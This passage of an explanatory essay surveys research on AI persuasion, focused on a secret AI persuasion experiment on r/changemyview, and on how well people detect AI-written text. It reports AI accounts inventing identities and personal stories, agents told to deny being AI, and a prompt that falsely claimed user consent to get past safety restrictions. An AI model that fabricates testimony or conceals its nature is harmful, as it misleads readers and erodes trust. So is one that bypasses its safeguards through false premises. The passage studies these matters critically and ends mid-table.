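The posters had also asked for an argument, unlike most people who encounter persuasion online. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people had not asked for. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued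 openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know its aim, whereas posters on r/changemyview knew that commenters were trying to change their minds but didn't know that some of the comments were written by AI. The two results are compatible if much of the effect comes from getting people to engage in the argument. Kalla points out that a chatbot cannot force its users to do that, whereas posters on r/changemyview volunteer. The deltas they award are therefore a poor guide to how a resident scrolling past a comment about bus lanes would react.

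### How much did the concealment add?

The researchers wrote on Reddit that an "unaware setting was necessary" to test the models' persuasive power in realistic conditions. This concern is reasonable, since people who know they are in an experiment may react differently. But the design had no condition in which posters knew that an AI had written the reply, so the study cannot show how many deltas the same comments would have won if they had been labeled as AI-written.

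The experiment was too small to establish whether labelling the messages would make them less persuasive, even if it had included a labelled condition. If a label cut the success rate from 17% to 12%, the researchers would have needed about 770 surviving posts in each condition, rather than the roughly 160 they had, for the customary 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Some of the advantage probably came from the writing itself. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared AI replies to posts from r/changemyview with human comments that had changed the poster's opinion, and overwhelmingly preferred the AI's. This suggests that the models write replies that people on such a forum like to read. It doesn't show that the replies would change their minds, because the crowdworkers were judging replies to other people's posts and had no opinion of their own at stake.

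### The invented lives

Many of the comments also contained invented testimony. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, giving his age at the time and the woman's. Another argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder found an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while opposing a ban on paid surrogacy.

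A real surrogate who had suffered would be unlikely to defend surrogacy, so a stranger's favourable account is some evidence that surrogates fare well. If a reader who is undecided about the ban trusts the surrogacy comment as much as she trusted her neighbour on the bus lanes, she moves from 50% to 80%. But a system whose task is to oppose the post can invent a contented surrogate whether or not real ones are contented, so she should have stayed at 50%. Any argument in the comment that she could check, such as one about the law in other countries, would be just as strong whoever wrote it.

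In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from an archive that Reddit let the moderators release after the experiment came to light. In 42.9% of the comments, the supposed writer claimed an identity, such as lawyer, immigrant or veteran. The supposed writer appealed to first-hand experience in 64.7%, which is possible without claiming an identity, for example by mentioning builders he has met who understand politics. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials. Three quarters referred to outside sources such as laws or research, which a reader could at least try to look up.

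Llama 3.3, a language model, labelled the comments one at a time. Jaidka and Ahmed read 100 of its identity labels, half of them positive, and found no systematic errors. For the experience labels, they relied on an earlier study that had validated the same scheme on the same forum. Two human raters closely checked 400 labels, but those were for cognitive biases. The percentages are therefore reliable enough to show that invented experience was routine, but not to support fine distinctions.

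Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the AI comments contained claims to authority far more often than human comments do. They took the human figures from earlier studies of the forum, in which most counter-arguments contained no such claim. Those studies covered different comments, and perhaps topics that invite fewer personal stories. Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison with human replies in the same threads.

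The personalised condition probably doesn't account for all the false identities, although The Decoder suggests it does. Jaidka and Ahmed's figure of 42.9% comes to 657 comments, but an equal split among the three conditions would put only 594 of the 1,783 comments in the personalised one. Unless the split was uneven or the labelling model overcounted by a tenth, some false identities must have come from models that had no information about the poster. Even reaching 594 would require every personalised comment to include a false identity.

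It is unknown whether the inventions won deltas, because the archive doesn't show which condition a comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics succeeded. Simply counting deltas for comments with and without a personal story would not settle the question, because topics such as grief or illness attract these stories and may also attract posters who are more willing to change their minds.

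### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and then informed the users on 26 April. Their announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI, and that the researchers had profiled people from their posting histories. The moderators also said that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on unwitting users.

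That alternative is limited because recruited raters can judge how convincing a comment sounds, but their ratings don't measure whether it changes the mind of the person who holds the opinion. The researchers argued that society needed to know how well such comments work in practice and that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They also said that a person had checked each comment. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule and apologised for it.

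The instructions for the profiling model fit poorly with this defence. They falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions. Alpert and Adams read the false statement as a way around the models' safety restrictions.

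The university's committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the principal investigator and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized more fully, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university promised an investigation, and its committee said it intended to review such projects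 more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

In an interview for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers can sometimes do without prior consent if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Participants must also be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk. Hurst added that an ethics committee might not have foreseen that pose. However, the researcher who approved each comment before it was posted could see it in the text.

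The experiment may also have harmed people who never interacted with one of the accounts. In remarks included in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Under the review model, users who learn of the experiment will raise their estimate of the share of fakes and discount every personal story a little more, including those posted by real survivors of abuse.

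### Who noticed?

The researchers report that throughout the experiment users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers were judging the success of their own deception, and a user who suspects an account may just stop replying. The forum's rules may also have kept people quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3, so some users evidently believed that calling an account fake normally broke the rules. Under such a rule, we would expect few public accusations even if some users were not fooled.

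Reddit was better at detecting the accounts than its users seemed to be. The researchers said its automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of 404 Media's reporting. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people, usually without alerting the owner. Alpert and Adams likewise state that Reddit removed 21, although they mention some confusion about the order of events. In their announcement, the moderators listed 13 accounts as still active and said Reddit had already removed the rest, which fits this figure. A Reddit spokesperson also told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

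None of this shows that Reddit could recognise AI writing. Spam filters can react to signs such as an account's age or how often it posts, which a sender with more patience than an academic team could disguise. Reddit also said it had not known about the project, so it had apparently removed the accounts one by one as fakes without seeing what connected them. The posters who had awarded deltas to those accounts learned who was behind them from the moderators' announcement in April.

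## Can people tell when a message was written by AI?

Most studies find that people are poor at telling AI-written messages from human-written ones, though a few have found readers who are nearly perfect. A reader who could pick out the AI-written comments on a forum still wouldn't know who had sent them, but she could disregard any personal experience they described, and she wouldn't have to discount every comment equally.

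### Hits, false alarms and d′

Researchers describe a reader's performance with two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of human texts that the reader calls AI. Someone who calls every text AI has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

A measure called *d′* ("d-prime") combines the two. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of how machine-like it is, and that she answers "AI" when the impression passes a threshold. Her impressions of human texts follow one bell curve, and her impressions of AI texts follow another of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

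d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. If her two rates are equal, d′ is 0 and her answers don't distinguish AI-written messages from human-written ones. If she becomes more suspicious, her threshold drops, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

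### Ten minutes with a hidden AI teammate

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested people who had no particular reason to suspect AI. They told participants they would work online with other participants, and put them in three-person text chats. In some groups, one or two of the teammates were AI agents. For ten minutes, each group ranked items for surviving a plane crash in winter, debated whom a self-driving car should kill, or invented a film plot. Each participant then said whether each teammate was human or AI, or answered "not sure".

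The agents had instructions to write at most 20 words at a time, use casual language, make small spelling mistakes, mention everyday human experiences and deflect any question about being an AI. Each agent checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and replied about half the time, so its messages did not arrive at regular intervals. Some agents encouraged their teammates and others contradicted them.

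The 786 participants made 1,572 judgments. They labeled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, and also 27.6% of the human teammates. Their d′, a measure of how well they could distinguish the two, was 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257), where zero means no ability. They therefore had very little ability to tell AI from human teammates, and possibly none. They were no more likely to answer "not sure" about an AI than about a person. Neither the type of task nor the agent's attitude made a reliable difference.

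Accuracy alone can also mislead, as it does in these results. When participants gave a definite answer, they were right 54% of the time, but they would have been right 56% of the time by always answering "human", because more of the teammates were human than AI.

Participants rated the AI teammates as slightly less human than real people, at 5.10 versus 5.40 on a seven-point scale. They may have noticed something odd without treating it as a sign of AI.

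Yan and colleagues also conclude that there was no skilled minority among the participants, who did poorly on average. Their evidence is weak because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell a good detector from a lucky guesser.

### How much is one reader's suspicion worth?

Suppose that 20 of the 100 comments on a forum are AI-written, a *base rate* of 20%. A reader with the hit and false-alarm rates of Yan's participants would suspect about 6 of the 20 AI comments and 22 of the 80 human ones. People would have written most of the comments she suspects, and her suspicion would raise the probability that a comment is AI-written only from 20% to 22%.

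Her verdict of "AI" has a likelihood ratio of 0.317/0.276, or 1.15. A verdict of "human" lowers the probability that the message was written by AI to 19%. Even if the true d′ were at the top of the interval and her false-alarm rate stayed the same, a verdict of "AI" would raise that probability only to 25%.

Other readers' opinions would help only a little. If ten people with these rates all independently judged a comment to be AI-written, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 4, enough to raise the probability to 50%. But ten such people would almost never all say "AI", and their judgments wouldn't be independent, because people tend to rely on the same cues.

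### The cues people rely on

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked people to judge whether a human or AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, home-rental and freelance-work sites. The 4,600 participants in six experiments were right 50% to 52% of the time, according to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). They also tended to make similar mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) reports that they took first-person pronouns, references to family, informal language and correct grammar as signs of a human writer, although none of these was reliable.

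The language models in those experiments are now old, but any later model can also mention a family or write informally. In a persuasive message, an invented detail like "My daughter takes the new bus to school" both makes the writer seem human and gives readers false evidence that the bus lanes work.

Yan's participants explained their judgments in about a dozen words each. Words such as "fast", "quick", "repeating" and "script" distinguished the explanations for mistaken judgments and for judgments of "AI". Similarly, in the chat logs, participants were more likely to suspect that a teammate was AI if the teammate replied quickly, and less likely if the teammate used conversational language.

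Both of these habits misled them. The AI agents used more conversational language than the humans did. They also replied more slowly on average across the whole experiment, although speed was not a reliable clue within groups of two people and one AI. Better signs of an AI agent were fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary, and a more positive tone.

Software could use these signs. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on the chats and tested it on groups it had not seen. It scored a random AI teammate higher than a random human one about 98% of the time. In groups with one AI, it identified the AI 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

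The model had an easier task than the participants because it learned from labelled examples of agents that all followed one of two sets of instructions, while the participants had no examples. The instructions required casual language in at least 90% of messages, which probably explains why conversational wording was a sign of an AI agent. Different instructions would produce different signs, so although these chats contained enough information to identify the AI, the same signs may not work elsewhere.

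### Readers who are almost always right

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found people who could tell AI-written text from human-written text, which Yan's participants could not do. The researchers paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, one at a time, and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of the 300 articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a language model had written another article with the same title and subtitle.

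Five of the readers often used AI for writing or editing. Russell and colleagues took their majority vote on each of the 300 articles, and it was wrong on only one. Individually, four of the five identified between 88% and 97% of the AI articles, while the fifth identified 59%. Four other readers, who did not use AI or used it only for other purposes, judged the first 60 articles and did little better than guessing. They were still confident, with an average certainty rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users on the same articles.

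The non-experts suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and thought that people wrote more grammatically than AI. The experts expected people to make more grammatical mistakes than AI, and knew words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed invented quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One expert had learned to watch for certain names, and "Emily" or "Sarah" did appear in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o. Because each expert relied on somewhat different signs, one could often catch what another had missed, so their vote was better than most of their individual judgments.

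Specialists did well in other languages too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 students and researchers in language technology, who judged texts in their native languages. Across 16 datasets and nine languages, their average accuracy was 87.6%. They scored close to 100% on answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site, but only 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Only one person judged each of these two sets, so the low scores could reflect either the texts or the reader.

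### Between guessing and near-certainty

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge whether 500 texts from ten genres were written by AI. Half of the texts were, and the readers were right about 59% of the time. If they mistook human texts for AI as often as they mistook AI texts for human, then a text with a 20% chance of being AI-written would have about a 26% chance after one of these readers judged it to be AI.

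Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested whether people could distinguish human-written posts from AI-revised versions. The 214 participants were right 49% of the time, which the researchers describe as near chance. Counting "don't know" as a wrong answer lowered this figure, as did the participants' tendency to assume that a person had written a post, since three quarters of the posts were AI-revised. Participants called 43.0% of the revised posts AI but only 22.4% of the originals, which shows a modest ability to tell them apart (d′ = 0.58) and is better than the 49% figure suggests. However, the study used only six original posts, so the difference may partly reflect peculiarities of those six.

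The table shows what such rates would mean for a reader who thinks 20% of the texts she sees are AI-written. For Russell's readers, it gives average individual performance on the first 60 articles, not the result of their vote.

| Readers and texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Probability of AI after a verdict of "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, chat teammates | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 22% |
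| Russell's non-experts, articles | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 | 22% |
| Joos's participants, revised LinkedIn posts | 43.0% | 22.4% | 0.58 | 32% |
| Russell's experts, articles | 92.7% | 3.3% | 3.3 | 87% |

The non-experts in Russell's study suspected nearly twice as many AI texts as Yan's participants did, but they also suspected nearly twice as many human texts, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

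*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. Participants rated how likely each piece was to come from a human or a machine, and the average ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that readers have no skill at all, because about 98% of the pieces were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability. The published counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people making 2,318 judgments comes to about two each, yet the paper gives a minimum of five.

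Counting published results can also make people seem worse at detecting AI than they are. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices, of which 17 concluded that people could not reliably beat chance and six concluded that they could. Only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were statistically significantly above 50%. But Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers, ignoring how many texts each had judged. By this method, even a perfect score from two readers would count as no better than chance. In one of the studies, two people who assessed applications to a physical-therapy course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

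### Why do the results differ so much?

Part of the gap comes from the task. In most of Wang's tests, readers saw a human text and an AI text side by side and chose the human one, which is easier than judging one text alone because they could compare the two. In signal detection theory, the accuracy of such a choice is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ measures how well the reader can tell the two kinds of text apart and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. An unbiased reader who sees one text at a time, half of them AI-written, scores Φ(d′/2). By these formulas, 87.6% accuracy on pairs implies a d′ of 1.63 and about 79% accuracy on single texts. The lower figure is a better guide to how well people judge a forum comment, since they have no human version to compare it with. The task doesn't explain the whole gap, because Russell's experts judged articles one at a time.

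Expertise seems to matter most, but the evidence comes from few people. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, noticed that the one who edited AI text every day was nearly perfect, and then recruited four more with similar experience, who did about as well. Recruiting people for their experience is more convincing than picking out the best scorers afterwards, but the study compares only five experienced readers with four others, and their experience was not randomly assigned. The experience that matters may be close work on AI prose, since general familiarity with AI does not appear to be enough. Yan and colleagues found no reliable link between detection and knowledge of AI, although their individual scores were too crude to reveal much.

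Length is also a plausible explanation, since a short text gives a reader less to go on. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the failure on Arabic tweets to length. If each passage of a text added independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long would double it. But a d′ near zero would still be small after doubling. Russell's non-experts read whole articles and did about as badly as people judging teammates from short chat messages. Longer texts probably help readers more if they know what to look for.

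Genre affects how well people can tell whether a text was written by AI, and longer genres are not always easier to judge. Wang and colleagues list a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which 203 people judged texts by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Average accuracy was 57% for news and 78% for social media comments. Kalashnikova and colleagues also found that genre mattered, with factual and highly structured formats easier to judge than more complex genres. Wang and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia text is hard to judge because models are trained on so much of it that they imitate it well.

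A more capable model can be easier to spot than a smaller one. In Joos's experiment, participants identified 48.9% of the posts revised by Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 37.2% of those revised by Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B. An Italian reader in Wang's study likewise found a small model tuned for Italian harder to identify than GPT-4o. For Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to identify than a smaller model. Larger models may write better but have a more recognisable style.

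Instructions to hide that style have had mixed results. Joos and colleagues asked models to adapt posts for LinkedIn and avoid sounding like AI. Readers identified 44.6% of these posts, slightly more than the 41.1% they identified when the instructions mentioned only LinkedIn. Russell and colleagues gave a model a guidebook based on their experts' clues, but the experts' vote still identified all 30 of the resulting articles. Wang and colleagues had more success when they told models how human writing differed from theirs, for example in its concrete names and numbers. The new texts closed the gap fully or partly in more than half of cases.

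It is unclear whether readers detect AI better when told to look for it. Ramos's review includes a study of only 21 people in which those who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. According to *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), Köbis and Mossink found in 2021 that warnings reduced trust in the texts but did not significantly improve detection. Joos, Loth and Kalashnikova all asked people directly about authorship, and most of their participants still did poorly. A warning may make people think about authorship more than it helps them recognise AI writing. The r/changemyview users who reportedly raised no concerns in 2025 had received no warning.

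### Can readers learn to do better?

Feedback is the explanation with the best experimental support. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same human text, but one was the real continuation and GPT-4o wrote the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn either the right answer after every pair or only their score at the end.

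Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, feedback very probably caused the difference. By the end, the feedback group was doing better than its average, because its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. The other group did not improve with practice.

Feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening a false assumption. Participants tended to think that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were about eight times as high when this was true as when it was false, compared with about three times as high with feedback. Feedback also made people's confidence more realistic. Without it, the participants who felt most certain were wrong more than half the time.

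The improvement is still modest for anyone reading comments one at a time. By the same formulas as before, 65.1% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, so a verdict of "AI" would raise the probability that a text is AI-written from 20% to 28%. In a 2021 study that Milička and colleagues summarise, Clark and colleagues instead gave people short lessons before the test, using written advice, labelled examples or pairs of texts to compare. Only the labelled examples produced a significant improvement, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* puts accuracy after training at about 55%.

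Judging more texts is no substitute for this kind of teaching. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that accuracy hardly rose as people judged more texts. Loth and colleagues report that readers improved somewhat over the first 15 to 20 items but got worse after about 30, when they were tired and increasingly called the news fake. Problems with their data make the exact turning points doubtful, but a forum user could easily read 30 comments in one sitting.

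A reader on a real forum seldom finds out whether her suspicions were right, much like Milička's group without feedback. People who edit AI prose for a living know which sentences came from the model, and this may be how Russell's experts learned. But their knowledge can go out of date. One expert caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 59% of the AI articles overall. OpenAI had since released o1-Pro, which used more contractions and slang, and the expert took these as signs of a human writer. The expert caught 17% of o1-Pro's articles, and none when the model also had the guidebook.

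## Do readers discount the machine or the motive?

A reader who recognises AI prose still has to guess the sender's motive. In most experiments so far, telling people that AI wrote a message has barely changed how much it persuaded them. Telling them what the sender wanted has made a bigger difference.

### A chatbot with its instructions on show

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two kinds of information directly. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before EU law began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal.

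Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what the survey page revealed about it. The control group of 509 people saw no notice. Another 494 saw a card explaining that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The remaining 497 saw a version of the card that also included the position the chatbot would defend, the text of its instructions, and a warning that it would try to change their opinion without admitting it.

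Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points among people who saw only the AI label. Among those who also saw the intent and instructions, it rose by 6.3 points.

A small difference between two groups doesn't show that a label has no effect, because a noisy experiment can miss a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an *equivalence test*, which requires the researcher to show that any effect is small. Before collecting data, they set bounds of 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested separately whether they could rule out a drop in persuasion of 3.7 points or more and a rise of the same size. With a 5% error rate for each test, passing both means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the bounds.

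Adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That is well within the 3.7-point bounds set for treating the effect as negligible. Those bounds were generous, since 3.7 points is nearly 30% of the chatbot's effect without a label, but the interval would also have fit within bounds of 2.1 points.

The fuller card lowered persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it reported looking for flaws in the arguments more often, and they judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. They weren't significantly angrier, and they stayed in the chat slightly longer than the control group. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues, but the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average, which makes this weaker evidence of a uniform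 effect.

It is unclear which part of the card caused the effect. The control group already tended to agree that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, at about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and the card raised this by only about 0.6. Many had probably guessed the motive, so reading that the chatbot had orders to hide it may have mattered as much as the motive itself. A notice that only named the campaign's goal might have a smaller effect.

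The comparison between the label and no label has a more serious limit here, because the label told almost nobody anything new. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a forum reader learned that a machine had written a comment she took for her neighbour's. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results don't cover AI content in feeds.

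### When some people believe they are talking to a person

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, came closer to testing a hidden source. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a doubtful belief that each had described. For 506 people this was a conspiracy theory, and for 449 it was another claim that most experts reject. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

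After two rounds of conversation, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the partner's supposed identity nor the writing style made a significant difference.

The deception only partly worked. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, though they may have differed from the others in other ways.

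Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. This is a likelihood ratio between two statistical models, one with no terms for identity or style and one with six such terms, including their combinations. Part of the figure reflects a penalty for the larger model's complexity, so it overstates the evidence about identity alone.

A later experiment with a similar design found that it did matter who participants thought they were debating. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dispute a conspiracy theory each of them held. Some participants knew they were debating an AI, while others believed their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make the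 human identities plausible, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 points with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2).

Some of that gap may come from who stayed in the sample of 554. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but the AI group had no matching exclusion. Judging from the degrees of freedom in their tests, about 182 people remained in the human-label group. Including the doubters would shrink the gap to about 4 points if their confidence fell by as much as the AI group's, or to less than 2 if it didn't fall at all. The doubters resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but none of these measures how easily a person is deceived.

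If the difference is real, it may still reflect the motives participants perceived. They rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and in a statistical model this gap in ratings accounted for 3.9 of the roughly 6 points. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had convinced them. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more personal subject than the ones Boissin's participants chose, and that people have become warier of AI.

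Older research also points to a small average effect. In a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, Huang and Wang found that AI and human communicators were about equally able to change attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

### A message with no name on it

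A forum comment is a single piece of text, so readers have no chat that might reveal its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested similar messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the argument to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or named no source.

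People in this study who saw no label were unsure of the source: 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest didn't know.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), a difference small enough that it would easily have passed Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered persuasion by 1.0 point. That difference was not significant, but a moderate reduction is still possible given the interval (−2.9 to 0.8). Among people who believed the label they saw, the estimated reduction was 1.8 points, just short of significance. Older participants responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

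The unattributed message did almost as well as the one attributed to a policy expert, within about a point. A Bayesian reader would give less weight to a message that might come from anyone, unless she thought the expert's name added nothing. Participants may have assumed that a survey would show them only sound information. Readers of an anonymous forum have less reason to assume this. Both labels included the word "expert", and a plain "written by AI" label might have done worse.

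### Arguments and testimony

All these experiments used messages that relied mainly on evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined what the AI wrote in conversations about conspiracy theories and how participants explained why they changed their minds. Larger drops in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or storytelling. Readers who are weighing facts and reasoning have little reason to care whether a person or a machine wrote the message, if they can check the facts.

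An AI label should matter more for testimony, such as the invented surrogate's story on r/changemyview. Boissin, Ballot and Gallegos did not test invented experiences, so their results offer little evidence of how a label would have affected comments like that one. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels might reduce persuasion more when AI messages become more personal.

Experiments with images suggest that people respond to a message's origin when it determines what the message proves. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An AI label might also lower belief in a fabricated personal story, but this is a guess based on experiments with images.

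### Suspecting a particular bias

People also discount an AI they can identify if they come to suspect its motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they accepted and most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. Another group read only that language models can be biased, with no direction given, and that AI companies try to correct this.

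Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken claim by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller change (95% interval 16% to 40%). Warnings that named the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning did. This fits the theory, because a reader who knows only that a sender is biased can't tell which way to correct.

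The warned participants wrote and argued more. Discounting the chatbot's messages helped them little, however, because it had instructions to be truthful and to defend the economists' view. Someone who wants to protect a false belief can therefore do so by accusing an honest source of bias. A drop in persuasion does not by itself show that people's judgment improved. This also applies to the 6.8 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which did not measure whether people ended up closer to the truth.

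### Games in which the right discount is known

Laboratory games can show whether people discount by the right amount, because the experimenter knows how often each message is true. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, gave 80 students the roles of consultants and clients. The client chooses project A, project B or a third option. One of the two projects, equally likely to be A or B, is worth $10 to her, and the other is worth nothing. The third option has a known value, drawn at random between $0 and $10. The consultant knows which project is good and recommends one, but earns nothing if the client takes the third option.

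In one version, everyone knows that the consultant earns $10 if the client picks project A and $5 if the client picks project B. In another, the consultant is equally likely to have this bias or to earn $8 from either project, and the client doesn't know which. The second version resembles an anonymous comment on a forum with a known share of lobbyists.

To maximize earnings, a client should accept a recommendation if the chance that it is true, times $10, exceeds the value of the third option. When the bias was known, consultants recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better, and B in 13% of the cases where A was better. A recommendation of A was therefore true with probability 0.87/(0.87 + 0.41), or 68%. Because the third option is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $10, the client should accept recommendations of A 68% of the time. The same formula gives the other rates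 in the last column.

| What the client knows | Recommended project | Clients who accepted | Rate that would earn the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant is biased towards A | A | 45% | 68% |
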